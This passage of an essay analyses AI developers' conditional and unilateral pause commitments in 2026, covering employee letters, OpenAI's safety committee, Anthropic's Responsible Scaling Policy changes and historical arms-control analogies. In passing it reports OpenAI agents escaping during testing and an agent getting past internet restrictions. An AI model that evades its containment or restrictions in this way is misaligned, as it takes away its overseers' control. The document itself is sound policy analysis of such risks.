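A public letter can also succeed at one company and fail across the industry. In early 2026, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist American military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use. Anthropic had refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by designating it a supply chain risk. But by then OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. The dispute was about military use rather than the pace of development, but a faction that wins a delay at company A faces the same danger that company B will take the business.

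### What a pause would cost the staff

Many employees of AI companies receive part of their pay in shares, whose value depends on future profits. An engineer at A might earn $400,000 a year and hold shares worth $3 million. If a pause cut the share price by 20%, she would lose $600,000, or a year and a half's salary. She would lose this money even if she left, so she has a reason to oppose the pause. She also has a reason to leave if B offers her new shares that are likely to rise in value and more interesting work than A can give her while training has stopped.

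The members of A's faction probably own shares too, so they would bear part of any sacrifice they asked for. This makes their warning more believable, but it may also make some of them reluctant to give it.

A company could prepare for a pause before it needs one. It could pay staff more in cash and less in shares, or buy back some of the shares they already hold. It could assign each researcher in advance to a safety project that would begin when training stopped, and put those with nothing useful to do on paid leave so that they did not join a rival. An early version of Anthropic's safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed the company to managing its finances so that it could support a pause. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. A company would have to spend much of the money for such plans just as its income was falling. Researchers who build more capable models may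 also take time to become useful at making them safe.

An outside guarantee would make these plans less damaging to A. If B has to pause as well, A's engineers have one less place to go, and A's shares should fall by less because B is not taking its customers. Directors who would reject a pause by A alone might then accept one. The faction may therefore be right that it can't deliver a pause without a guarantee, even though its demand looks to the regulator like an excuse for delay.

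### The employees' letter of July 2026

The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" made a similar demand on a larger scale. The letter had 1,134 signatures when they published it on 28 July 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026). Some signatories worked at smaller companies such as Thinking Machines. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Sutskever, who by then ran his own company, Safe Superintelligence.

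The letter's signatories wrote that leading companies believed they were close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They also wrote that the tools for coordinating a slowdown do not yet exist, The Decoder reports. They wanted the American government to help build those tools for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The letter did not call for a pause, and the signatories wanted a guarantee, or at least the means of providing one, to come before any restraint.

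This resembles what the outnumbered officials did before the Bonn summit, when they encouraged outsiders to push their own governments. But it was a much weaker threat than the OpenAI staff's letter of 2023, in which nearly everyone at a single company demanded one decision and said they would leave if they did not get it. In 2026 more people signed, but they were spread across many companies, asked a government for help, threatened nothing, and disagreed about what should follow. Employees could make a stronger threat by pledging to stop work once enough colleagues had made the same pledge.

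The senior signatures on the letter may mean that the cautious side had grown from a faction into the management, in which case it could deliver much more. Altman said at the time that the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios, so a chief executive who wants a pause can order one without waiting for the government. The signatures may instead mean that the letter asked so little of the companies that executives could sign it safely. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes OpenAI's statement of support, which said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it, and offered to contribute to work led by the government. The statement set no date and named no model that the company would hold back.

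On the first day, 267 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names, according to akrolsmir's copy of the list, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They may have feared their employers or disliked publicity, but an outsider cannot count on anonymous signatories to act together later.

### Legal support for an internal veto

Altman's removal and return in 2023 set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Because a nonprofit controlled the company, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could object to the new structure. In October 2025, they used this power to obtain terms that strengthen an internal body, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board.

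The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the committee's powers:

- It oversees how OpenAI and its affiliates handle safety and security when they develop and deploy models.
- It can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the business gives it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security.

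The memorandum also protects the committee from the business it oversees. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the business's board, though he can attend the latter's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Zico Kolter was the first chair under these terms. On safety and security questions, the business's directors may consider only its mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit appoints those directors and can remove them. It must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco.

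The Delaware terms are similar. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they also require that, within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, not sit on the board of the business. The other directors can sit on both boards, so most of the people who would have to defend the committee may also be responsible for the business.

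Not For Private Gain, a campaign that monitored the restructuring, called the duty to put the mission first on safety a critical foundation. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Both assessments can be right, since a committee can have extensive formal powers and never use them.

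These terms are a clear improvement on the Superalignment promise. They specify who can stop a release, and they give somebody outside the company standing to complain if management ignores the decision. They are less clear about what happens before a release. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and its approval right may reach training and internal use, but the memorandum mentions only halting a release. That would not have prevented the July 2026 intrusion. The attorneys general also cannot make engineers stay. If the committee stopped a valuable model and the staff threatened to leave, the directors would have a stronger legal position than in 2023 but might face the same choice.

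The committee can act only on what it knows, and the employees who know most may be afraid to speak. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, enacted in September 2025, addresses part of the 13 employees' 2024 complaint. Frontier developers may not punish certain employees for reporting a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and may not use contracts to prevent such reports. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide a way to report anonymously inside the company.

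These protections cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so many of the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" would not be covered. They also do not cover disclosures to the press or to a rival. A covered employee at OpenAI who believed that management was bypassing the safety committee, and that a catastrophe could follow, could tell the attorney general's office, which signed the memorandum. SB 53 would protect her from retaliation, but she would still depend on the attorney general or the committee to act before the company released the model.

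## What is the case for waiting until others are bound?

Suppose A's faction wins the internal argument. The safety committee will stop the release, the directors will support it and the engineers will stay. Some people who care a great deal about safety would still advise A to carry on until B has to hold back too, because they think a careful company that stops alone makes the world more dangerous.

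Anthropic made this argument in its voluntary safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It wrote that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which takes advanced models and a lot of money. It would also lose customers, and probably some of its influence over governments and other companies. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

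The argument starts from the combined risk that all developers pose to the public. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year A has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and B has a 6% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 7.9%. If A stops and B carries on as before, the chance falls to 6%. So A's pause makes the world less safe only if it raises B's own risk above 7.9%. That could happen if B took over A's customers, grew faster and no longer had a careful competitor to keep up with. But B's risk could also fall. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team that knows it is far ahead can be more careful and still stay ahead. Anthropic's policy contains no estimate of either effect, so even readers who accept its reasoning can't tell whether its conclusion follows.

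Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how a careful company may lower its rivals' risk. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this the Race to the Top and thinks it works best for the leading company, but he conceded that it works to some extent from behind and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, emphasized the first concession, because a company that can set an example from second place has less need to be first. He also thought that Anthropic's own practices were far from adequate, in which case spreading them does little to make up for a faster race.

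Every developer can use the argument at the same time. A, B and a third company may each believe that it is the careful one, and reason that stopping would achieve little because the other two will go ahead anyway. All three then go ahead, and each helps create the risk it treated as unavoidable.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restates the original promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The company defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. If a model reached a level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to stop. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on the blog of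 the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause.

The company changed many details over the next two years while keeping the promise itself:

- In October 2024 it doubled the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed tests. It also stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards.
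- In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below.
- In May 2025 it decided that its current security standard did not have to withstand sophisticated insiders.

By early 2026 the thresholds were becoming hard to apply. One concerned models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to identify the most pressing risks from models that pursue goals of their own, and explain how it had reduced them. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that it was getting harder to be confident of this.

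Two weeks later, on 24 February, the company replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and removed the promise to pause. It explained that the old policy had committed it to keeping its own models' risks acceptable regardless of what other developers did, whereas society is affected by the total risk from all developers. The timing alone doesn't show whether the company was mainly avoiding a pause or fixing unworkable rules. A promise to pause places little burden on a company until the company nears the point of having to keep it, which is also when it would be most likely to notice that its rules were unworkable.

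Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The difference is clearest for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep records of all critical development work, have AI search those records for threats, assess its models' behaviour, and publish reports on the results. Its recommendation for the industry is a safety standard: a developer should be able to argue strongly that nobody, including a hostile state or its own chief executive, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause one. Anthropic could therefore complete every activity in its plan and continue training without meeting the standard.

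### When Anthropic would still delay

Anthropic retained some promises to delay but made them depend on its competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, lists three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It is well ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a "highly capable" model like its own | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead |
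| Its competitors are safe | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs, as far as it can tell |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

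None of these covers the case of A and B as most people imagine it, in which a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case. It did write that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases outside the list, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. But a company is always free to pause, and the difficulty is convincing others that it will.

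Anthropic calls a model highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. That happens if models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the rate of progress. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that the effective scale of training grows ninefold. Doubling the rate would mean two such years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI, or the rate it would expect without such help, whichever is faster. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and seem likely that continuing the trend would bring further acceleration. In July 2026 Anthropic specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would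 have slowed much more without AI.

On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors in a filing that it had met this threshold. In a technical report dated a day earlier, it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the two documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and explained that both statements could be true, because the policy lets the company count acceleration it expects, and the filing relied on expectations about future models.

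If Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model, its duty to delay depends largely on how far ahead it thinks it is. The company told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei, writing at the end of the month, called the postponement of the company's next training run a proactive step rather than a response to a security or safety risk.

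### Who judges whether the conditions hold

Anthropic mostly makes this judgment itself. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do about it. If they want to go ahead mainly because competitors would pose the same danger anyway, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors. The company must then publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are a real check on the reasoning that lets every developer blame the others, though everyone who applies them belongs to the company or to a trust it set up.

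Outsiders can also disagree with the company about its own models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated from the private figures that it was 1.97, Zinner reports, and most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded from METR's public findings that it had been crossed (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Whoever makes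 the estimate has a lot of discretion when a duty depends on whether it comes out at 1.97 or 2.

Judging a competitor is harder still, since B has no reason to show A its unreleased models. Anthropic acknowledged that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its best judgement. It is bound as the leader only if it has clear evidence that nobody is close. It is bound to match safe competitors only if it has strong evidence about all of them, and one secretive company is enough to prevent that. So when the evidence is unclear, Anthropic has no duty to delay. A more cautious company could instead promise to delay unless it had strong evidence that a careless rival was about to overtake it.

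Anthropic wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for their models' safety and whether that case is good enough. If so, Anthropic's present discretion to assess its own models is a stopgap, and the argument for waiting is also an argument for setting up third-party review quickly.

### Leaders, followers and different kinds of delay

The fear that careless developers will set the pace is most persuasive when two companies have equally good models. If one stops, the other immediately takes the lead.

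A company that is clearly ahead can delay without giving up first place, but only for as long as its lead lasts. If A is three months ahead, it can spend six weeks on safety and still be six weeks ahead, but spending six months would lose it the lead. Anthropic commits in its policy to delay when it has a significant lead and no safe competitor to match. The policy doesn't define a significant lead, so A could decide under the same terms that three months was never significant.

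The argument is weaker in another way for a company that is behind. A company in third place has no lead to give up, so it can hardly claim that it must continue in order to keep a careless company out of first place. It would have to rely on what it might do later, once it had caught up. It may still lose money, staff and influence by stopping, and its stopping does less good than a leader's would, because the leading models are the most likely to be dangerous.

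A company's losses also depend on what it delays. If A holds back only the public release, its researchers can still study the new model, though they lose some of the income that pays for their research. A halt in training also leaves A with its existing models, and engineers who would have been training the next one can work on safety instead. The harm grows with time, as B's models improve and A's best model becomes a worse guide to the dangers at the frontier. So the claim that a careful company would lose its ability to do safety research is a strong objection to stopping alone for two years, but a weak one to holding back a release for six weeks. Anthropic's policy refers to delaying "AI development and deployment" together, without distinguishing between them.

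Anthropic has some experience of the milder kind of delay. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a large part of a lead of several months. He presumably meant this as evidence of sacrifice, and it is. But Anthropic was still among the most advanced developers that autumn, so the delay is also evidence that a leading company can lose much of its lead and stay near the front. One case can't show that this would always happen.

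Another limit of the argument for waiting is that it assumes a careful company can build advanced AI safely. If nobody can, it makes little difference who builds it first. Amodei believes it can be built safely, and he gave this as one of his reasons for rejecting a complete stop, along with AI's benefits and the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That promise does not depend on what rivals do, although Anthropic would again be the judge.

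### The offer of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic applied the same reasoning to an industry-wide halt. The company wrote in a blog post that the world should have a way to slow or temporarily halt AI development, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, possibly faster than society can manage the consequences. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described the proposal as asking the industry to agree on a brake before it needs one.

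Anthropic declined to stop alone. According to Quartz (2026), it reasoned that one company's pause would change who leads the field without giving the world the wider deliberation it needs. A credible slowdown would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The company thought this would be difficult because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. Anthropic pointed to the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

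Under its policy, Anthropic matches competitors that are safe, even if they are moving fast. Under its June offer, however, it expected to slow down if competitors slowed down. A developer that trusted its own safeguards might accept the first arrangement and refuse the second.

Conditions like these become much harder to meet as the number of developers grows. If five developers all have to agree, and each independently has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all five will is 33%. Some of the developers would be in China, where an American company has few ways to check what they do.

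OpenAI took a different position in a report published the day before, arguing that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. The two positions are compatible, but together they leave nobody to go first, because Anthropic can wait for OpenAI and developers abroad, and OpenAI can wait for governments.

### What other developers have reserved the right to do

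OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow for the possibility that their rivals will be less careful. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets its rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other developer.

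In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers adopt them, so its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not specify what a rival would have to do, or how far it could then weaken its own safeguards.

These clauses start from different defaults. OpenAI keeps its safeguards in place until it can show that a rival has done a specific thing, so it leans towards caution when it lacks information. Under Anthropic's policy since version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay until it has evidence about its competitors, so without that evidence the policy leans towards going ahead. Google DeepMind kept its options open without saying what evidence would matter. OpenAI's wording is the most useful of the three for A's faction,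 because managers who want to relax a safeguard have to prove their case publicly. But B can still weaken A's safeguards under that wording by lowering its own.

### Is a conditional promise worth anything?

In June 2026 the newsletter Tech Trenches called Anthropic's offer "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that at least one rival would always refuse. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the offer was a genuine call to slow down, and that Amodei seemed to want to keep going at full speed.

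The objection is strong against the June offer, which one determined rival could defeat. It is weaker against the policy, because the promise to delay when well ahead doesn't require anyone else's cooperation. Even the June offer could influence a rival that would like to slow down but fears being overtaken. If B believes that A will follow, B risks less by slowing down. This only works if B knows what would count as matching and how soon A would respond. According to Scientific American, Anthropic gave few such specifics. Anthropic could keep the condition and make the offer more useful by naming the developers it has in mind, the evidence it would accept and the number of weeks within which it would stop.

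A more serious charge is that Anthropic broke its word. Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among the things that made him doubt what kind of company Anthropic is, saying it had abandoned unilateral commitments to slow or stop when the company could not show that the risk was acceptable. He also listed Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that Amodei replied with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, very aggressive filtering of biological information, the dispute with the Pentagon and support for SB 53. thezvi accepted that Anthropic had sacrificed a lot by doing these things, but thought that circumstances had forced it to act in several cases.

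Amodei's examples are relevant to whether Anthropic makes sacrifices, but they don't address the complaint about the promise. A company can make sacrifices often and still be unreliable about the one commitment others were counting on.

The better defence is that the old policy was never as firm as people supposed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. On this view, version 3.0 replaced a promise the company would probably have abandoned under pressure with narrower ones it is more likely to keep. It also added regular risk reports and a way for outsiders to review them. An accurate statement of what a company will do is more useful to a regulator than an ambitious promise the company won't keep.

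This defence clears Anthropic of breaking a contract, but it gives others less reason to rely on the company's promises. Williams and Freund read the old policy as a commitment to pause, and many employees and outsiders probably did too. If it was always open to revision, they had less assurance than they thought. The remaining promises can also be revised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can propose a change to the policy, and the board can approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If B made its models safer because Anthropic had promised to match it, Anthropic could withdraw the promise under its own rules, and B might not find out until the day the change took effect.

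## What is the case for restraint before any guarantee?

Developer A could also hold back first and ask for guarantees afterwards. For a while it would bear the losses from the delay alone, with no assurance that anyone would ever share them. Some people would still advise this. They may think the model is too dangerous to release on any terms, or expect a real sacrifice to persuade B and the regulator where promises have failed. They may also believe companies copy good practice once one of them has shown it is possible.

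### When the rival's choice matters less

People who argue for waiting claim that A's restraint achieves little if B goes ahead, but this is truer of some dangers than others. Suppose A's model is good at finding security flaws, and criminals could use it to break into hospitals. If B already sells an equally capable model, the criminals will use that one, and A's delay protects hardly anybody. But if the danger is that A's own agents will escape during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, A can prevent it by not running them until it can contain them, whatever B does.

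The case for pausing is also stronger when a company's own model is more dangerous. If A's chance of causing a disaster in the earlier example were 30% instead of 2%, the combined risk would be 34.2%, and B's own 6% would have to rise more than fivefold before A's pause made a disaster more likely. A company with a model that dangerous can hardly justify continuing on the grounds that its rival is careless.

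Even when the danger is misuse, a delay helps if rivals need time to catch up. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a small group of partners used Mythos for cyber defence while Anthropic was holding it back, from February to June 2026. Anthropic released it generally only when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. In October the company said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Unless another model reached that level much sooner, the partners had several months to repair flaws before attackers could get the same ability without Anthropic's safeguards.

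Rival executives accept the principle. On 14 September Altman wrote that competition between American companies could not justify recklessness, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026). On 30 November OpenAI went further, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, Tech Trenches reports. Neither statement makes restraint conditional on what others do. But A's management could agree with both statements and still put the risk of its own model at 2% while the faction puts it at 30%.

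### What a sacrifice can prove

On 12 September 2026, after several chief executives had called for a slowdown, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Sacks was asking for a costly signal, an action that an insincere party would lose too much by imitating.

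Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A government sinks costs when it spends something up front that it cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. It ties its hands when it does something that will hurt it later if it backs down, such as making a public threat. A developer sinks costs when it leaves a finished model unsold for four months. It ties its hands when it announces that it will not train before a certain date, because its staff and the press will notice if it starts early.

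A large sacrifice does not by itself prove that a developer is sincere. In the two games described earlier, each developer gets 2 if both race. If A persuades B to hold back, a sincere A also holds back and gets 4, while an insincere A can rush and get 5. Being believed therefore gains an insincere A 3 but a sincere A only 2, so the insincere A would be willing to give up more to be believed. B would therefore learn very little about A's sincerity from a big donation to safety research.

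To show sincerity, a sacrifice has to hurt a pretender more than it hurts a sincere company. Lost time may do this, because a developer that plans to win the race needs every week, while one that hopes nobody will race can more easily give some up. A delay could then be long enough to deter the pretender but short enough for the sincere developer to accept. Letting in outside inspectors works similarly, since inspection does the most damage to a company with something to hide.

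### Recruits, customers and the press

Amodei's "race to the top", in which a careful company raises its rivals' standards by example, gives A another reason to go first. Some recruits tell other companies why they turned them down, and Amodei sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. Rivals can also adopt safety techniques that the company publishes, and the public can oversee the industry better with detailed analyses of the risks. Amodei compares this to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it because nobody organises it.

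Safety policies spread in roughly this way. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. But developers who copy a practice also copy its faults. The accident at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during development. That September, according to Infobae, Altman wrote that such policies had been good for their time but covered the deployment of finished models and not what happens during development.

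Going first can also lose a company customers. According to Constantin, Amodei said that Anthropic's safeguards against biological misuse are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use this to win customers from Anthropic. Recruits' stated reasons for choosing a company are an uncertain guide as well. thezvi suspected that some candidates praise Anthropic's safety practices to seem a good fit, which would lead the companies they turn down to overestimate how much those practices matter.

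The mechanism favours short delays over long ones because it depends on others still wanting to work for the developer, buy from it and imitate it. They might not want to if it held back a model for two years.

### Osgood's plan

Charles Osgood, an American psychologist, tried to work out how one side's restraint could lead to the other's in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The United States and the Soviet Union each refused to disarm first, and formal negotiations were getting nowhere. Osgood proposed that one of them begin alone with a series of small concessions, a method he called graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. The side that begins follows several rules:

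- It announces the series and its purpose before taking the first step.
- It says what each step will be and when, and carries it out on schedule even if the other side has promised nothing.
- It invites the other side to respond, without making a response the condition for going ahead.
- It chooses steps that the other side can check, and never gives up so much that it could no longer defend itself.
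- It takes larger steps if the other side responds. If the other side takes advantage, it resists that particular act and then returns to the plan.

Osgood expected the other side to dismiss a single concession at first as a trick or propaganda, so he thought the side that moved first had to keep making concessions for a while without any reward. A conditional promise fails at this stage because it expires if the other side doesn't respond.

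A superpower could be this patient because it kept enough nuclear weapons throughout to deter an attack. Developer A has no equivalent. If B uses A's two-week delay to get ahead, A cannot recover the lost time by retaliating. But if A had a three-month lead, it could make several two-week delays and still be ahead, which would give it time to see whether B responds.

### The nuclear cuts of 1991

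The nearest thing to a full-scale trial came almost thirty years later. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He also took strategic bombers off alert. Bush called on the Soviet Union to take similar steps but did not wait for it to agree. Mikhail Gorbachev replied eight days later with similar cuts and added a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By contrast, the two countries had spent nine years negotiating START, the treaty on long-range weapons that they had signed that July.

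Bush had unusual reasons to hurry. A failed coup in Moscow in August had raised fears about who would control thousands of small, portable warheads if the Soviet Union fell apart. American commanders also had little use left for nuclear artillery in Europe. Because Bush was giving up weapons he could spare and Gorbachev wanted cuts too, Gorbachev's quick answer is weak evidence of how a hostile or ambitious rival would behave. Bush also announced most of his cuts in one speech, rather than in the gradual series Osgood had in mind.

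A first move can get an answer within days and still leave both sides arguing for decades about whether they kept their word. The two presidents had exchanged public pledges, with no treaty, inspections or agreed count of the warheads. The United States finished dismantling its ground-launched warheads in 2003. Russia said it had made most of its own cuts, but American officials came to doubt it, and neither side had a procedure for settling the question. Some thirty years after the pledges, American estimates still put Russia's short-range warheads at 1,000 to 2,000, compared with about 200 for the United States.

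### What developers held back in 2026

AI developers ran several smaller trials in 2026, without calling them that.

| What the developer did | Trigger | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could see | Whether a rival matched it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, February to June | The model's skill at cyberattacks | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account | The release in June, but not the start in February | No clear case |
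| OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, August | The Hugging Face intrusion | Training time | OpenAI's own statement | No clear case |
| Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, 12 September | Concern about the pace of AI, by its own account | Little at first, then some secrecy | Whether evaluators arrive and what they report | OpenAI, the same day |
| OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, September | An agent that got past internet restrictions | A competitive cost that OpenAI did not quantify | OpenAI's own statement | No clear case |
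| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Its researchers' safety concerns | Sales of the new model | That the model did not come out | No clear case |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining, held back general releases and adopted a 14-day wait, announced 30 November | A higher safety standard, by its own account | At least six weeks on one training run, and delayed launches | Very little of the training delay | OpenAI called for limits but announced no new delay |

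The Mythos delay is the most convincing sacrifice on the list, because it was long and concerned a model that Anthropic could already have sold. But it was a poor signal while it was happening. Anthropic did not announce the model until April, according to Tech Trenches, so for the first two months no rival could have known there was anything to match. Amodei described the cost in October, four months after the delay ended. Osgood would have preferred that he announce the delay in February, though that would also have told competitors, and perhaps spies, that the model existed.

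Over the same months, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 because American officials required it. This is evidence that a government can make a developer hold back, but it doesn't show that one developer's restraint leads others to follow.

### The pledge that OpenAI matched

On 12 September, Amodei published his first essay on pacing at 10 a.m. Eastern time. He promised that Anthropic would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access close to an employee's, whatever other companies did. Altman endorsed the essay two and a half hours later, by Berkowitz's timeline. He called the evaluators a great idea and added that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

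Google was less definite. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, posted that the essay's direction was correct and that the details needed working through. He made no promise about evaluators in that post. Later in the month, Google and other companies signed the White House accord, which Amodei describes as advocating similar steps across the industry.

This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer's first move can prompt another to respond, but it needs qualifying. Before Amodei's essay, OpenAI had already said that it would work with other developers on voluntary standards "with or without government support", though Amodei's pledge gave it something specific to copy. Both companies also faced pressure unrelated to each other's example. KIOS's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously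 worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic that week and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Berkowitz thought that putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others.

Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027 also became public that Saturday, and he gave safety work as the reason. He had given the interview on Friday, before the essay came out, so this was not another answer to Amodei.

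Promising to admit evaluators is easier than keeping the promise when they ask to see something secret. OpenAI matched the pledge within hours, but by early December thezvi judged that neither company had fully kept it. He welcomed the fact that both had let evaluators in, but neither was giving them the full access of an employee, partly because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

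Besides declining to wait for an antitrust waiver, Altman wrote two days after the pledge that companies needed no legislation to begin earning trust and would need the government mainly for international coordination, according to Infobae. He said that OpenAI already wrote an explicit safety case before any round of reinforcement learning that it expected to increase capabilities greatly. A company can do this alone, and it covers a stage of training that delaying a release does not. On who should move first, Altman agreed with the regulator in the imagined case.

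### OpenAI's pauses after its accidents

OpenAI has stopped more work than any pledge required. On 18 August 2026, it said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

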